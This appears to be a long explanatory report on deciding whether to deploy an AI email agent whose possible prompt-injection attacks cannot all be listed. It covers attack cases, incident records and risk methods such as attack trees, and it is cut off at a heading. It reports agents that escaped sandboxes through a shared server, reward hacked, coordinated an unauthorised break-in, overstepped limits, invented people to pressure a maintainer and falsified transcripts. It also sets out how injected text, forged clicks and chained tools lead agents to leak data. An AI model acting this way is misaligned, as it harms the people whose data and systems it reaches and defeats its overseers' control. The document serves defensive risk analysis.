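# Deciding whether to deploy an AI system whose possible attacks cannot all be listed

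## The decision, and why the possible attacks cannot all be listed

Companies and public bodies now have to decide whether to deploy AI systems that read text from strangers and act on it. For example, a company that receives several thousand customer emails a day could let an AI system read each message, look up the customer's account in the company's database and send a reply that no employee has checked. Customers would get answers within seconds, but anyone who knows the company's email address could send text to a system that has access to the database.

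Such a system is an agent, a language model that plans, uses tools and acts over several steps towards a goal. A tool is any software the model can call, here the mailbox, the database query and the send function. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (ASD's ACSC, 2026), by six cyber security agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom, adds external data sources, memory and planning workflows to the usual parts. The agencies write that each part widens the attack surface, meaning all the points and ways through which an attacker could influence the system.

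The attack that matters most for the email agent is prompt injection, in which a model follows instructions hidden in content it reads, against its user's or operator's wishes. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which the company's own attack software planted a malicious email in a user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to draft an out-of-office reply, the agent came across the planted email, followed its instructions, and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation. Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak, in which the user is the attacker and uses an input to get the model to give help that its safeguards should refuse.

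### The choices and who makes them

The company has four options. It can release the feature as planned, release it with limits (for instance, by having the agent write drafts that an employee sends), delay until some test or control is ready, or refuse and leave the work with its staff. NIST's *Manage*, part of a playbook on AI risk from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, lists four responses to a risk: mitigate it, transfer it, avoid it or accept it. Refusal avoids the risk and limits mitigate it, but any release, however limited, also means accepting the risk that remains. NIST also asks organisations to consider whether an AI system is the right solution for the task.

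Developers, deploying organisations and regulators all make decisions of this sort. The developer, which trains the model or builds the agent, decides whether to offer the feature and with which default settings. It knows the model but not the customer database. The deploying organisation decides which data and tools to connect. It knows how much harm a leak would do, but it usually can't inspect the model. A regulator can permit a class of uses, with or without conditions, or forbid it, but generally knows less about any single deployment than the other two.

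As a cautious default, the six agencies advise organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks, and never to give them broad access to sensitive data. On a strict reading, this advice rules out the email agent as first described, since most customer databases are sensitive.

### Three reasons why no list is complete

A reviewer can't check a defence against a list of every possible attack, partly because the input is natural language. NIST's glossary defines an *attack surface* as a set of points on a system's boundary where an attacker can try to enter, cause an effect or extract data. The company can list those points (the inbox, the attachments and the database fields that customers fill in themselves), but not everything people may write there. If a model has a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens (the word fragments it reads), there are 10^500 possible messages of 100 tokens.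 Most are gibberish, but there are still far too many meaningful ones to test. OpenAI wrote of an "effectively unbounded surface area" for its browser agent, which may encounter hostile text in emails, calendar invites, shared documents, forums and arbitrary web pages.

Blocking known phrases helps little, because attackers rephrase. In OpenAI's *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026), Thomas Shadwell and Adrian Spânu write that early attacks could be as crude as a direct command in a Wikipedia article, while later ones read like office correspondence. One email that outside researchers reported in 2025 opened with pleasantries about restructuring materials, listed plausible action items, and mentioned in passing that the recipient's assistant had full authorisation to retrieve and submit employee data. It worked in 50% of tests with one user request. Shadwell and Spânu compare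 detecting such a message to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

OpenAI also trained a model to search for attacks automatically, and it found strategies that had appeared neither in the company's human red teaming (attacking one's own system to test it) nor in outside reports. So the list that skilled people had compiled was incomplete, and nobody could say how many more attacks it was missing.

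Unbounded input would matter less if the software kept data and instructions apart. A web form accepts any text too, and for years attackers exploited that through SQL injection. SQL is the language in which programs query databases. A careless program would paste a visitor's text straight into a query, so if the text contained a fragment of SQL, the database could run it. Developers fixed this without having to list malicious strings. They adopted parameterised queries, in which the program fixes the query's structure first and the database never reads the visitor's text as a command. This also blocked attacks nobody had thought of yet. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (2026) explains why the same fix doesn't work for language models. A parser can use SQL's grammar to tell code from data, but natural language has no such grammar, and developers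 train models to follow instructions wherever they appear.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, put this in mathematical form. They consider models in which trusted instructions and untrusted text pass through the same internal representations, as in a standard transformer, the design behind current language models. Suppose an ideal observer sees one such representation and has to guess which kind of text it came from, with both equally likely. The lowest error rate the observer can reach is

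error = ½ × (1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, measures how far the two sets of representations lie apart: 0 if they have identical distributions, 1 if they never overlap. At a TV of 0.98 the best possible guess is still wrong 1% of the time. Pant and colleagues add that the same content has infinitely many encodings (look-alike characters, base64, meaningless suffixes) and that finite training cannot cover them all. They conclude that no defence inside the model can guarantee that its decisions about tools depend only on what a text means and never on how somebody has encoded it.

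The theorem depends heavily on the overlap. Raw tokens clearly overlap, since the word "write" has the same representation in an instruction and in a customer's email. For the deeper layers, where the model has taken context into account, Pant and colleagues assume the overlap and cite published attacks as support. The theorem also allows the error to be very small, and it does not apply to designs that enforce separation by other means, such as a separate program that decides whether each tool call goes ahead. In *Anthropic's Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection*, the security writer Bruce Schneier (2026) takes roughly the position these limits suggest, that prevention is impossible in the general case but blocking in specific cases is getting much better.

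Tools, memory and other agents also combine in ways nobody designed. *Formal Security Analysis of Agent Protocol Composition* (2026) builds on a failure that security researchers at Snyk Labs reported. An agent had one set of tools for fetching web content and another for converting files, including local ones, into text. When a user asked for a summary of a web page, hidden instructions on the page led the agent to read local data with a file-conversion tool and send it to the attacker with a web tool. Each action looked valid by itself, and the harm was visible only in the sequence.

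The email agent poses the same problem. The company wants it to read messages, query the database and send replies, and together those three permissions let a stranger request a copy of someone else's account. An agent with ten tools has 100,000 possible sequences of five calls, and reviewing the ten permissions separately does not cover them. *Securing Multi-Tool AI Agent Chains With Dynamic, Real-Time Compositional Policies* (2026) assumes no specific adversary and describes the threat as individually authorised calls that add up to permissions no policy was meant to grant.

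Memory and other agents lengthen these paths. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in multi-agent systems, identifies eight recurring attack paths in the literature and notes that one execution may contain several of them. Interaction between agents can turn a local compromise into a system-wide or persistent failure. If the email agent keeps notes, a malicious instruction it stores on Monday could take effect on Thursday, when the inbox contains no attack.

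Some failures can happen without an attacker. ASD's ACSC and its partners describe an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which might disable security updates because they require reboots. They call this specification gaming. Similarly, an email agent with a target for closing complaints could close them without replying. Agents may also misread an ambiguous request, or pass an invented fact to another agent that treats it as true, and the error then spreads through the whole system.

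The agencies warn that two widely used catalogues of attacks, from the software security project OWASP and the research organisation MITRE, focus on language models and may miss attacks unique to agents. This gap may be closing, since the agencies' reading list includes a newer OWASP catalogue for agents. But even a complete catalogue would leave out failures that involve no attacker, such as the agent that closes complaints to meet its target.

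### What the NCSC and OpenAI concluded

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published on 8 December 2025, David C, technical director for platforms research at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), sets out the practical consequences. He argues that a language model has no internal distinction between data and instructions and only predicts the next token. Developers can train a model to prioritise instructions, mark untrusted passages or try to detect attacks, but each method tries to add a distinction that the underlying technology does not make.

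David C proposes treating the model as an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a privileged program that someone with fewer privileges tricks into using its privileges for them. Developers can fix an ordinary one, but in his view a language model stays confusable, so organisations can only make attacks less likely and less damaging. He therefore advises designers to assume, as the worst case, that the attacker has direct access to the agent's tools. If the remaining risk is too high for the system, he says, a language model may be the wrong technology for the job. He says only that there is a good chance that nobody will ever properly mitigate prompt injection the way parameterised queries mitigated SQL injection. His advice holds without more certainty, because the company has to decide based on the models it can get now.

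David C also passes on a rule from an online exchange involving Simon Willison, who named prompt injection in 2022: when a model processes text from some party, its privileges drop to those of that party. The email agent could then look up only what the sender could. The Record's *UK intelligence warns AI 'prompt injection' attacks might never go away* reports that the person who proposed the rule acknowledged it would "massively limit the capabilities of AI agents". David C worries that organisations will skip such limits, as many websites once skipped protections against SQL injection, and learn from a decade of breaches.

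Two weeks later OpenAI wrote that prompt injection, much like scams and social engineering, is "unlikely to ever be fully 'solved'". This statement deserves some weight because OpenAI was writing about its own product, against its commercial interest. But OpenAI reached a different conclusion than the NCSC did. It kept the browser agent on the market, committed to finding and patching attacks faster than outsiders could exploit them, and advised users to stay logged out where possible, check confirmation requests and give narrow instructions.

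In *OpenAI says prompt injections that can trick AI browsers like ChatGPT Atlas* (Nolan, 2025), Charlie Eriksen of the firm Aikido Security said that red teaming catches obvious failures but doesn't change the underlying dynamic, and that it was reasonable to doubt whether the trade-off made sense for everyday users. Neither he nor the NCSC disputes OpenAI's premise. The disagreement is over which uses justify the remaining risk. In June 2026, OWASP's Ariel Fogel still called prompt injection an "unresolved problem" (Poireault, 2026, *Prompt Injection Remains Unsolved, OWASP Researcher Warns*), but strong test results for one model have since led to headlines such as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser based prompt injection*.

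### Unlisted attacks and unlisted harms

The company cannot foresee the wording of every malicious email, but it can work out much of what any email could achieve, because the agent can act only through its tools. If the agent's database account can read only the sender's own record, no email can make the agent fetch another customer's record.

OpenAI makes this argument by analogy with human customer service. Employers expect customers to mislead staff sometimes, so their software limits the refunds an employee can give. Suppose the company let its agent issue refunds, and a separate program capped them at £50 each and 200 a day. The company could lose at most £10,000 a day through refunds, and it can work this out without knowing anything about the attack. Willison (2026) also considers the possible harm, and would not recommend deploying a system in which prompt injection could cause irreversible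 damage.

Capping harm in this way often works, but not always. The cap must be somewhere an attacker cannot change it through the agent. Some harms can also come from the text of a reply alone, such as a false promise to a customer or a link to a fraudulent site, and limiting database access does not prevent them. A browser agent can take many of the actions a person can take in a browser, so the list of possible harms also becomes long and hard to complete.

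### Residual risk and three tests

Residual risk is the risk that remains after all chosen safeguards are in place. NIST's glossary defines it in nearly the same way. NIST also calls it "the sum of all unmitigated risks" and asks organisations to document it for those who buy or use the system. Many risk assessments add up only the risks on their list, so they underestimate the total.

Risk acceptance is a recorded decision by a named, authorised person to bear a stated residual risk. US federal agencies have a formal version, which NIST describes in the entry *authorization to operate*. A senior official authorises a system and explicitly accepts the risk to the agency, individuals, other organisations and the nation. The person who signs therefore accepts some of the risk on behalf of other people. In the email case, these are the customers, who have not been asked. The signer can state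 a harm and its size even if no one has thought of the attack that would cause it, for example that an unknown attack might expose up to 500 customer records before monitoring stops it.

*Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, by Collman, Rogero and Brewer, offers three tests for judging whether an organisation has dealt properly with unknown threats. The paper was published through the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the dangers of advanced AI, but it gives the writers' own view and not the institute's. Under these tests, a safety framework should manage the threats that people concretely understand, offer ways to understand the risks better, and account for the threats that people do not yet concretely understand. This is like crossing a minefield, where one has to avoid the mines one can detect, get better at detecting mines, and somehow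 also avoid stepping on those one can't yet detect.

Collman and two colleagues applied the tests to the published frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI, in versions from December 2023 to March 2025. Most of the companies tried to manage known threats, and some did research that would improve detection, but the frameworks largely lacked provisions for threats not yet understood. Collman and colleagues are concerned with human extinction, but the tests do not depend on that, and they drew partly on the petroleum industry. Firms in that industry call a risk "known" once they have documented it with either a manager's sign-off or a mitigation plan, and "unknown" until then. They investigate accidents and near misses to move risks from the unknown group to the known.

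Collman and colleagues also want developers to put a number on the total risk, including risk from unknown sources. This proposal is easier to dispute, because a probability for attacks nobody has imagined may be little better than a guess. They reply that others can criticise an explicit guess and the people who made it can update it.

If the company's only defence for the email agent is a filter for known injection phrases, it has managed only some of the threats it understands. Paying outsiders to attack the agent would improve the company's detection of threats. Of these measures, only the restricted database account addresses threats not yet understood, because it also works against emails that nobody has written yet.

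## What agent security incidents show about unforeseen failures

The company with the email agent can begin with what has already gone wrong elsewhere, since each incident shows a path that at least one organisation failed to close. Four questions make an incident useful for the decision:

1. Was the type of attack or failure already on a published list?
2. Had anyone foreseen this particular path?
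3. Which permission turned the failure into harm?
4. What stopped it, or would have stopped it?

A company can protect itself partly by reading lists of known attacks if the type of attack in an incident was already on one, but if nobody had foreseen the attack path, the company needs to know which tighter permission or safeguard would still have prevented or limited the harm.

Who was attacking also matters. An outsider may attack a deployed agent, which is the main danger for the email agent. A criminal may use an agent to break into somebody else's systems, and a company faces that threat whether or not it deploys an agent. Sometimes there is no attacker, and an agent does damage while pursuing its assigned task.

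Early reports of an incident can mislead readers about its cause. In mid-July 2026, Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data, announced that an autonomous agent system running on an unknown model had broken in. A few days later, OpenAI said that the models were its own, as Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports. Nobody had told the models to attack Hugging Face, but most readers of the first announcement would have assumed that a criminal was behind the attack.

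### Attacks on deployed agents

The closest precedent for the email agent is EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot that the firm Aim Security disclosed in June 2025. Copilot answers questions by searching a user's emails and documents. In the demonstration, an outsider sent the user an email containing hidden instructions. When the user later asked Copilot about a related subject, Copilot retrieved the email along with internal documents. It then followed the instructions and put internal information into a web address that the user's software loaded automatically, so the user did not have to click anything.

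This type of attack was already well known. In 2023, OWASP put prompt injection at the top of its list of risks for language-model applications, and the researcher Johann Rehberger showed that chatbots could leak data through automatically loaded images. Microsoft had installed a filter for injected instructions and restricted outside links, but it had not foreseen the combination that got past both defences. The leak was possible only because Copilot was allowed to read a stranger's email alongside confidential files and its answers were allowed to trigger a request to an outside server. Microsoft repaired the flaw on its own servers and said that no customers had been affected.

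In July 2026, Manifold Security demonstrated a different kind of attack, against Anthropic's browser agent, Claude for Chrome. *AI agent security* (Constantin, 2026) reports that another browser extension could fake the user's click on one of nine built-in tasks, and the agent would then read the user's email, documents and calendar. A filter for prompt injection would not catch this attack, because it needs no malicious text, but a check that the click came from a person would have stopped it. Forged user requests are an old problem in web security, but a reviewer using a list of attacks on language models could easily have missed this one. The fake click was harmful because the agent already had access to the mailbox, and the attack was silent because a setting let the agent act without asking.

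### The break-in at Hugging Face

OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of how well they could exploit software flaws. OpenAI had switched off some safeguards to measure the models' full abilities, and ran each agent in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer, with no direct internet access. The agents could install software packages through a shared internal server that had internet access. They exploited flaws in this server to exchange messages and get online. They then found Hugging Face credentials that users had left exposed, and used them to get into the platform's production systems between 11 and 13 July. OpenAI says they ran code on 41 production servers. Hugging Face said the agents had accessed five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

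OpenAI invited two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, to study the agents' behaviour. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. Many had tasks that were impossible because of errors in the test. Within hours they had worked out how to produce the expected answers without solving the tasks, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they had got the answers. METR concludes that the agents apparently attacked mainly to learn how the scorer worked. The scorer made no such check, so the attack did not improve the agents' scores, as OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains.

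Much of this was reward hacking, a known type of failure in which a system earns its score by unintended means. OpenAI described an example about a decade ago, in which a program playing a boat-racing game kept collecting the same targets instead of finishing the race. The coordination had less precedent, and OpenAI calls the incident the first known case of a collective of automated agents attacking without authorisation.

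Whether anyone should have foreseen the path is in dispute. OpenAI describes "a rare and unexpected confluence of events", while California's attorney general calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". OpenAI's own timeline gives each side something:

- **12 May:** An agent left a note on the package server asking other agents for a missing file.
- **26 May:** Agents reached the internet through the server. Around the same time, an internal team noticed the messages and some of the forbidden internet access.
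- **27 June:** A security alert led responders to the improvised message board. On-call staff advised that the test did not have to stop.
- **5 July:** After the agents' activity had crashed the server, responders found that agents had gained administrator rights. They closed the known routes, and cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July.
- **8 July:** Agents began getting out again, by new routes through the same server.

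Nobody could have listed the software flaws in advance, because even the server's developer did not know about them. But six weeks earlier, OpenAI staff had seen agents use this server as a way out. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the July outage did not understand the significance of the message board. The attorney general has the stronger argument on this point, because OpenAI could have foreseen the path just by passing on what its staff had already seen.

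The permission that mattered most was the server's internet connection, and a credential shared by all the agents made the attack worse. None of OpenAI's safeguards stopped it. METR found that the attack wound down after many of the agents' runs ended on 12 July, but could not establish why so many ended together. OpenAI's monitoring raised an alert a week later, about agents that were by then attacking the company's own network. Later testing by OpenAI found that the instructions and surrounding software it uses in ChatGPT could reduce the models' tendency to compromise infrastructure in this test more than a hundredfold, and that its automated reviewer would have flagged many of the dangerous actions. These results are encouraging for deployed products, but OpenAI was testing against behaviour it already knew about.

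### The lawsuit against OpenAI

State governments reacted within weeks. The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* announced a joint demand by 15 states, and the Alabama Attorney General (2026) issued a subpoena on 24 August. California sued on 16 November. In the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, the state accuses OpenAI of knowingly testing dangerous models in a flawed environment without proper oversight, and of missing or ignoring signs that agents had already escaped. The state is suing under its unfair competition and public nuisance laws, and seeks court orders, the surrender of any profits from the alleged violations, and a penalty of $2,500 for each proven violation by each defendant.

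OpenAI's spokesman Drew Pusateri replied that the suit appeared to single out the company over a challenge that every major AI lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*). This is a better answer to the charge that OpenAI was unusual than to the charge that it missed warnings, because a problem that every lab knows about is, if anything, easier to foresee.

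The complaint and OpenAI's technical report also differ on how OpenAI found out that it had lost control. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims that it noticed only after hearing from Hugging Face, and the state treats this as a sign of serious gaps in monitoring. The technical report credits OpenAI's own alert on 19 July, three days after Hugging Face had published. For a company considering an agent, the case shows that a warning staff record and then set aside may later appear in a complaint.

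### Other harm without an attacker

OpenAI's disclosure prompted Anthropic to search its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (Anthropic, 2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs in which a model could have reached the internet. In six of them, which Anthropic groups into three incidents, a Claude model broke into a real organisation's systems. The prompt had told the models that they were in a simulation without internet access, but they did have access because of a misunderstanding between Anthropic and Irregular, the firm that ran the test environment.

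In one incident, the fictional target shared its name with a real website. The model attacked the real company in four runs and got into a database holding several hundred rows of production data. In another, a model published a malicious software package in a public registry, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it within about an hour. In the last, a model scanned roughly 9,000 targets and broke into one company's application.

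Anthropic writes that the models used basic techniques, such as exploiting weak passwords, which any catalogue of attacks would include. But the paths they took depended on a coincidence of names and on a configuration error that neither firm knew about. Internet access again made the damage possible, though here both firms believed they had withheld it. So a written list of an agent's permissions is reliable only after someone has checked it against the running system.

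The public registry's security systems removed the malicious package. The newest of the three models stopped by itself after concluding that its target was real, but the oldest continued after recognising that it was in a real system. The two victims Anthropic managed to reach had not noticed anything.

Similar disclosures followed. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) reports that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet during a cybersecurity test and breached another company's systems, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K3 used an unintended internet connection to look up answers to its test. Cheating on tests was already a familiar failure, and blocking internet access would have prevented both incidents.

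*Incident Report*, from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, covers a single evaluation that AISI ran 122 times with seven models. AISI had deliberately left the agents' internet access on. In 10 of the runs, agents took a total of 19 unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations. The worst came from an agent that tried to get harmful code accepted into a public software project and invented several people to press the maintainer into approving it. The maintainer refused. AISI's security team then noticed anonymised traffic leaving a test machine, and the institute stopped all the runs within an hour. It found no evidence of real-world harm, but writes that in several cases harm was narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

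Human attackers had used the same trick before. In the XZ Utils affair of 2024, someone used invented supporters to gain a maintainer's trust and insert a back door into a widely used compression tool. AISI had not expected an agent to do this unprompted. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and recorded its approval, but admits that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough" as models improved.

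### Attacks carried out with an agent

Townsend (2026), in *First Agentic AI Data Breach Reported to Spanish Regulator*, describes a breach that Spain's data protection agency is investigating. An AI agent allegedly logged in, found a vulnerability and then accessed personal data. Attackers have taken each of these steps for decades, but it is new that one agent apparently combined them. The login gave the agent its initial access, and an account with access to fewer functions might have given it less to probe. While these events remain allegations, we cannot tell from them whether anyone had foreseen this sequence of steps.

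India's national computer emergency response team, CERT-In, has seen both criminals using agents and agents exceeding their tasks. Its advisory of 15 October 2026 describes a financially motivated campaign in which attackers used freely available agent software against Indian organisations. The software cut the time between first access and final damage from days to a few hours. Victims that had only partly fixed the weaknesses suffered a second, larger attack within days.

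Separately, several AI developers told CERT-In that their models had entered Indian organisations' live systems during research and evaluation, and had read business records that included personal data. The models could do this because the organisations had left credentials exposed or given cloud services overly broad roles. None of the organisations detected the access. CERT-In calls the weaknesses behind all the recent agent-driven incidents "conventional", which suggests that ordinary security work would have stopped many of them.

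### Known types, unforeseen paths

Nearly every case above fits the pattern of a known type of failure reached by an unknown path, but this is partly because of how people describe incidents. Any incident belongs to a known type if the description is broad enough ("software did something its owner had not authorised"), and the same incident is new if the description includes every detail.

A stricter test counts a type as known only if the designers could have learned from a published description which control to apply. EchoLeak passes, since the literature on prompt injection already contained warnings against combining outsiders' text with confidential data in a system that can send data out. Anthropic's incidents and those in India pass too. The fake click on Claude for Chrome passes only if the designers also read about web security. The Hugging Face break-in passes in part. From the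 literature on reward hacking, OpenAI could have learned to expect cheating and to seal the sandbox, but it would have found little reason to prepare for hundreds of agents dividing up the work. The fake identities in AISI's test are similar, because goal-directed deception by agents had been "largely theoretical" until recently, according to AISI.

The record probably also makes known types of failure look more common than they are. Investigators classify a failure afterwards, when they know what to look for. The victims in India and those that Anthropic reached missed intrusions that used ordinary methods. An entirely new kind of failure would be even harder to notice, and failures that nobody notices never enter the record. A company therefore should not infer that most failures are of known types just because most recorded ones were.

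"Unforeseen" also covers different situations. Microsoft had defences but did not anticipate the combination that beat them. Anthropic did not know that the connection was open. AISI knew that its connection was open, but relied on a judgement made for weaker models. Some OpenAI staff had seen the earlier escapes. Only some of these organisations failed to imagine an attack. Others needed to check a configuration, review an old decision or get a warning to the right person, all of which are easier than inventing new attacks.

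The answers about permissions are the most useful for the email agent. In most of these cases, someone could have named the dangerous permission beforehand without knowing how the failure would happen, and limiting such permissions is the most direct remedy. Some of the incidents stopped because a maintainer became suspicious or a test run happened to end. The email company could not count on either, and its customers might be the first to notice a leak.

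### What incident records cannot give

The company would also like to know how likely such a failure is, and a count of incidents cannot tell it. Take the figures from Anthropic and AISI:

| | Incidents declared | Runs with unauthorised action | Runs examined | Share of runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 3 | 6 | 141,006 | 0.004% |
| AISI | 1 | 10 | 122 | 8.2% |

Anthropic's record contains three times as many incidents as AISI's, but the share of runs with an incident is about 1,900 times as high in AISI's record. The comparison reverses because Anthropic's record covers far more runs. Most incident reports do not include the number of occasions on which something could have gone wrong.

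Even these two shares measure different things. Anthropic searched a large collection of tests, most of which presumably gave the model no reason to look outside. AISI ran one hard challenge with internet access switched on, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the task look impossible by legitimate means. Its 10 runs were not independent, because agents found and reused accounts and files left by earlier ones. The share also differed by model, with nine of the 10 coming from the 43 runs that used Anthropic's Mythos 5 and one from the 35 that used GPT-5.6 Sol. AISI writes that it cannot yet say how likely such behaviour is in other contexts, and neither figure is an estimate for an agent that answers customer emails.

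Organisations also choose what to report. California alleges that OpenAI told investigators it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but disclosed only 27 publicly. If that is right, a count based on public reports would miss about two thirds of OpenAI's incidents. Disclosure dates are also an unreliable guide to when incidents happened. Anthropic's earliest incidents date from April, but it found them in July, after OpenAI's disclosure prompted it to search. A chart of disclosures by month would show a sudden rise in the summer of 2026, but part of that rise would come from Anthropic's search rather than a change in how models behaved.

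According to The Decoder, METR wants AI companies to log such incidents systematically and open the most serious ones to independent investigation. This would reduce selection bias, but companies would also have to log runs without incidents before anyone could calculate how often incidents occur. The logs may be unreliable. METR found that agents had falsified small parts of roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated from the Hugging Face attack, and its investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents that they describe as often unreliable.

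Lists of incidents often mix demonstrations with losses. EchoLeak and the fake click on Claude for Chrome were researchers' demonstrations, whereas criminals in India were after money. A demonstration proves that an attack works under the researchers' conditions, but not that anyone has used it or how much a victim would lose. It is therefore of little use to insurers, who need records of actual losses. Official descriptions can also obscure whether a model was released. The Pennsylvania Attorney General announced that OpenAI "released" the experimental model, while OpenAI describes it as an internal prototype that it never intended to release. A database compiled from press releases would misclassify the case.

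The law firm Lowenstein Sandler cautioned after the first two disclosures that they "do not establish an industry pattern". More incidents have been disclosed since, but the ones disclosed by OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI all come from cybersecurity tests, where the task was to break into something. Three of the four are known to have run without the usual safeguards. An email agent has a milder task and should have its safeguards on, but it regularly reads messages from hostile strangers, which the agents in those tests did not.

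Finally, the incidents on record involve models that a company may no longer be able to buy, or never could. Anthropic's newest model behaved best of the three, but Anthropic warns against drawing conclusions from three uncontrolled cases, and a more capable model can do more damage if it goes wrong. The email company should therefore ask its supplier whether the conditions behind each incident still hold for the model on offer and, if the supplier says they don't, which test shows this.

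## Threat modelling that starts from possible losses

The email company can learn from incidents elsewhere which permissions have turned failures into harm. It still has to work out what could go wrong in its own system, which security engineers call threat modelling. It can check the email agent against each entry in a catalogue of known attacks. Or it can list the losses it could not accept, such as one customer's records reaching a stranger, and work back from each loss to the events that would have to happen first.

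### What catalogues of attacks are good for

In August 2026 OWASP published a new top ten list of security risks for language-model applications, which OWASP (2026) describes as the work of hundreds of experts drawing on thousands of incidents. Prompt injection comes first, followed by sensitive information disclosure and excessive agency, according to SC Media's *OWASP updates top 10 security risks for LLM applications*. Excessive agency means that a model has more functions, permissions or autonomy than its task needs. OWASP also keeps a short list for agents, which it calls "a clear starting point". MITRE's much longer catalogue, ATLAS, describes attackers' tactics and techniques against AI systems, along with mitigations and case studies.

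These catalogues save a team from rediscovering what others already know. For example, people who have never built an agent might not think of delayed attacks through its memory. Catalogues also provide shared names, which make incidents comparable. *MITRE ATLAS OpenClaw Investigation Discovers New and Likeliest Techniques* (Sundar, 2026) describes how MITRE mapped incidents involving OpenClaw, an open-source personal agent, to ATLAS. MITRE could then identify the "chokepoint" techniques that attackers relied on, which are good places to put a defence.

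But a company that has covered every attack in a catalogue has not covered every possible attack. *MITRE ATLAS Grows through Collaboration with CTID and Industry* (Cunningham and Dotter, 2026) reports that one phase of a single project added more than 45 techniques and sub-techniques to ATLAS, and that MITRE now updates it every month. Some additions may only refine old entries, but a company that had covered all of ATLAS before such an update would have gaps afterwards without having changed anything. STRIDE, an older list of six threat types that software designers have used for decades, had no category for attacks specific to AI agents, so *ASTRIDE* (2025) adds one.

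A ticked entry on a list of attacks can also be weak evidence of protection. In *Agents of Chaos*, Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues (2026) found 284 distinct attacks on agents and 452 safeguards across 98 sources. The sources linked a particular safeguard to a particular attack in 660 cases, but had directly assessed the safeguard against that attack in only 278 (42%). Even in those cases, strong protection was uncommon. *Connecting the Dots in Agentic AI Security* (2026) warns against confusing the range of threats people know about with the range they have tested.

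The number 284 also depends on how one counts. Truong-Le and colleagues may treat hidden instructions in a web page, an email and a document as one attack, because all three exploit the same weakness. Each entry therefore covers a huge number of possible messages. The count excludes hallucinations and other ordinary model errors.

OWASP's ranking shows how hard it is to tell which entries matter most. Infosecurity Magazine's *Prompt Injection Remains Biggest LLM Risk, Despite Limited Incidents* reports that prompt injection would not have made the top ten if OWASP had ranked risks by the raw number of incidents. OWASP's explanation is that teams work hard to prevent injection, so few clear cases reach public databases. This is plausible, but it means that injection's first place depends on practitioners' judgement. OWASP's main advice, which resembles the NCSC's, is that designers should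 assume attackers will eventually get past the model, and this advice doesn't depend on the ranking.

### Attack trees

Analysts often work back from a loss by drawing an attack tree. *Attack Trees* (Schneier, 1999) puts the attacker's goal at the top and the ways of reaching it on branches below. To open a safe, a thief can pick the lock, cut the safe open or learn the combination. These alternatives form an OR branch, which is as easy as its easiest option. To overhear the combination, the thief must both listen in on a conversation and get the owner to say the combination during it. These steps form an AND branch, which fails if any part of it fails.

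Schneier also puts prices on the branches. In his made-up example, the cheapest attack that needs no special equipment is to bribe someone who knows the combination, for $20,000. Suppose the owner pays this person more, so that a bribe would cost $80,000. The thief can then switch to threats, which cost $60,000. Raising the cost of a bribe by $60,000 therefore raises the cost of the cheapest such attack by only $40,000.

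### How MATRA works

*MATRA* (Van hamme, Vissers and colleagues, 2026) describes a four-stage risk assessment for agents. The assessment starts from possible losses and uses attack trees.

The analyst first draws a data-flow diagram, which maps the system's processes, data stores and outside parties and marks the boundaries where data passes between parties that trust each other to different degrees. The diagram shows which assets need protection, such as databases and passwords, and how text from an outsider could reach them.

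Next, the people responsible for the business rate how bad it would be for each asset to lose its confidentiality, integrity (the correctness of its data) or availability. An impact is low if recovery is quick, moderate if recovery takes effort and extra resources, and high if the company suffers major disruption or losses and may never fully recover. They rate these impacts for each plausible source of trouble, whether an accident or an attacker. The outcomes that could really happen in this system become impact scenarios, such as "an outsider obtains customer records".

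In the third stage, the analyst draws a tree for each scenario, with the scenario at the top. The second level has the objectives, all of which an attacker must achieve. The third has the techniques for each objective, and the fourth has the specific paths in this system, such as an injection through a support email. The analyst uses the OWASP lists and ATLAS to find techniques, but only after the company has decided which losses it can't accept.

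The last stage is scoring. For each path, the analyst combines two judgements: how the attacker's ability compares with the skill the path requires, and how likely the path is to work against the existing controls. The result is a low, moderate or high likelihood. The likelihood of the whole scenario is then

likelihood = minimum across objectives of (maximum across the paths to each objective)

The maximum reflects that an attacker will take the easiest path to an objective. The attacker needs every objective, so the minimum reflects the hardest one. Risk is likelihood multiplied by impact. Each is scored 1 for low, 2 for moderate or 3 for high, so risk ranges from 1 to 9.

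### A malicious customer's email

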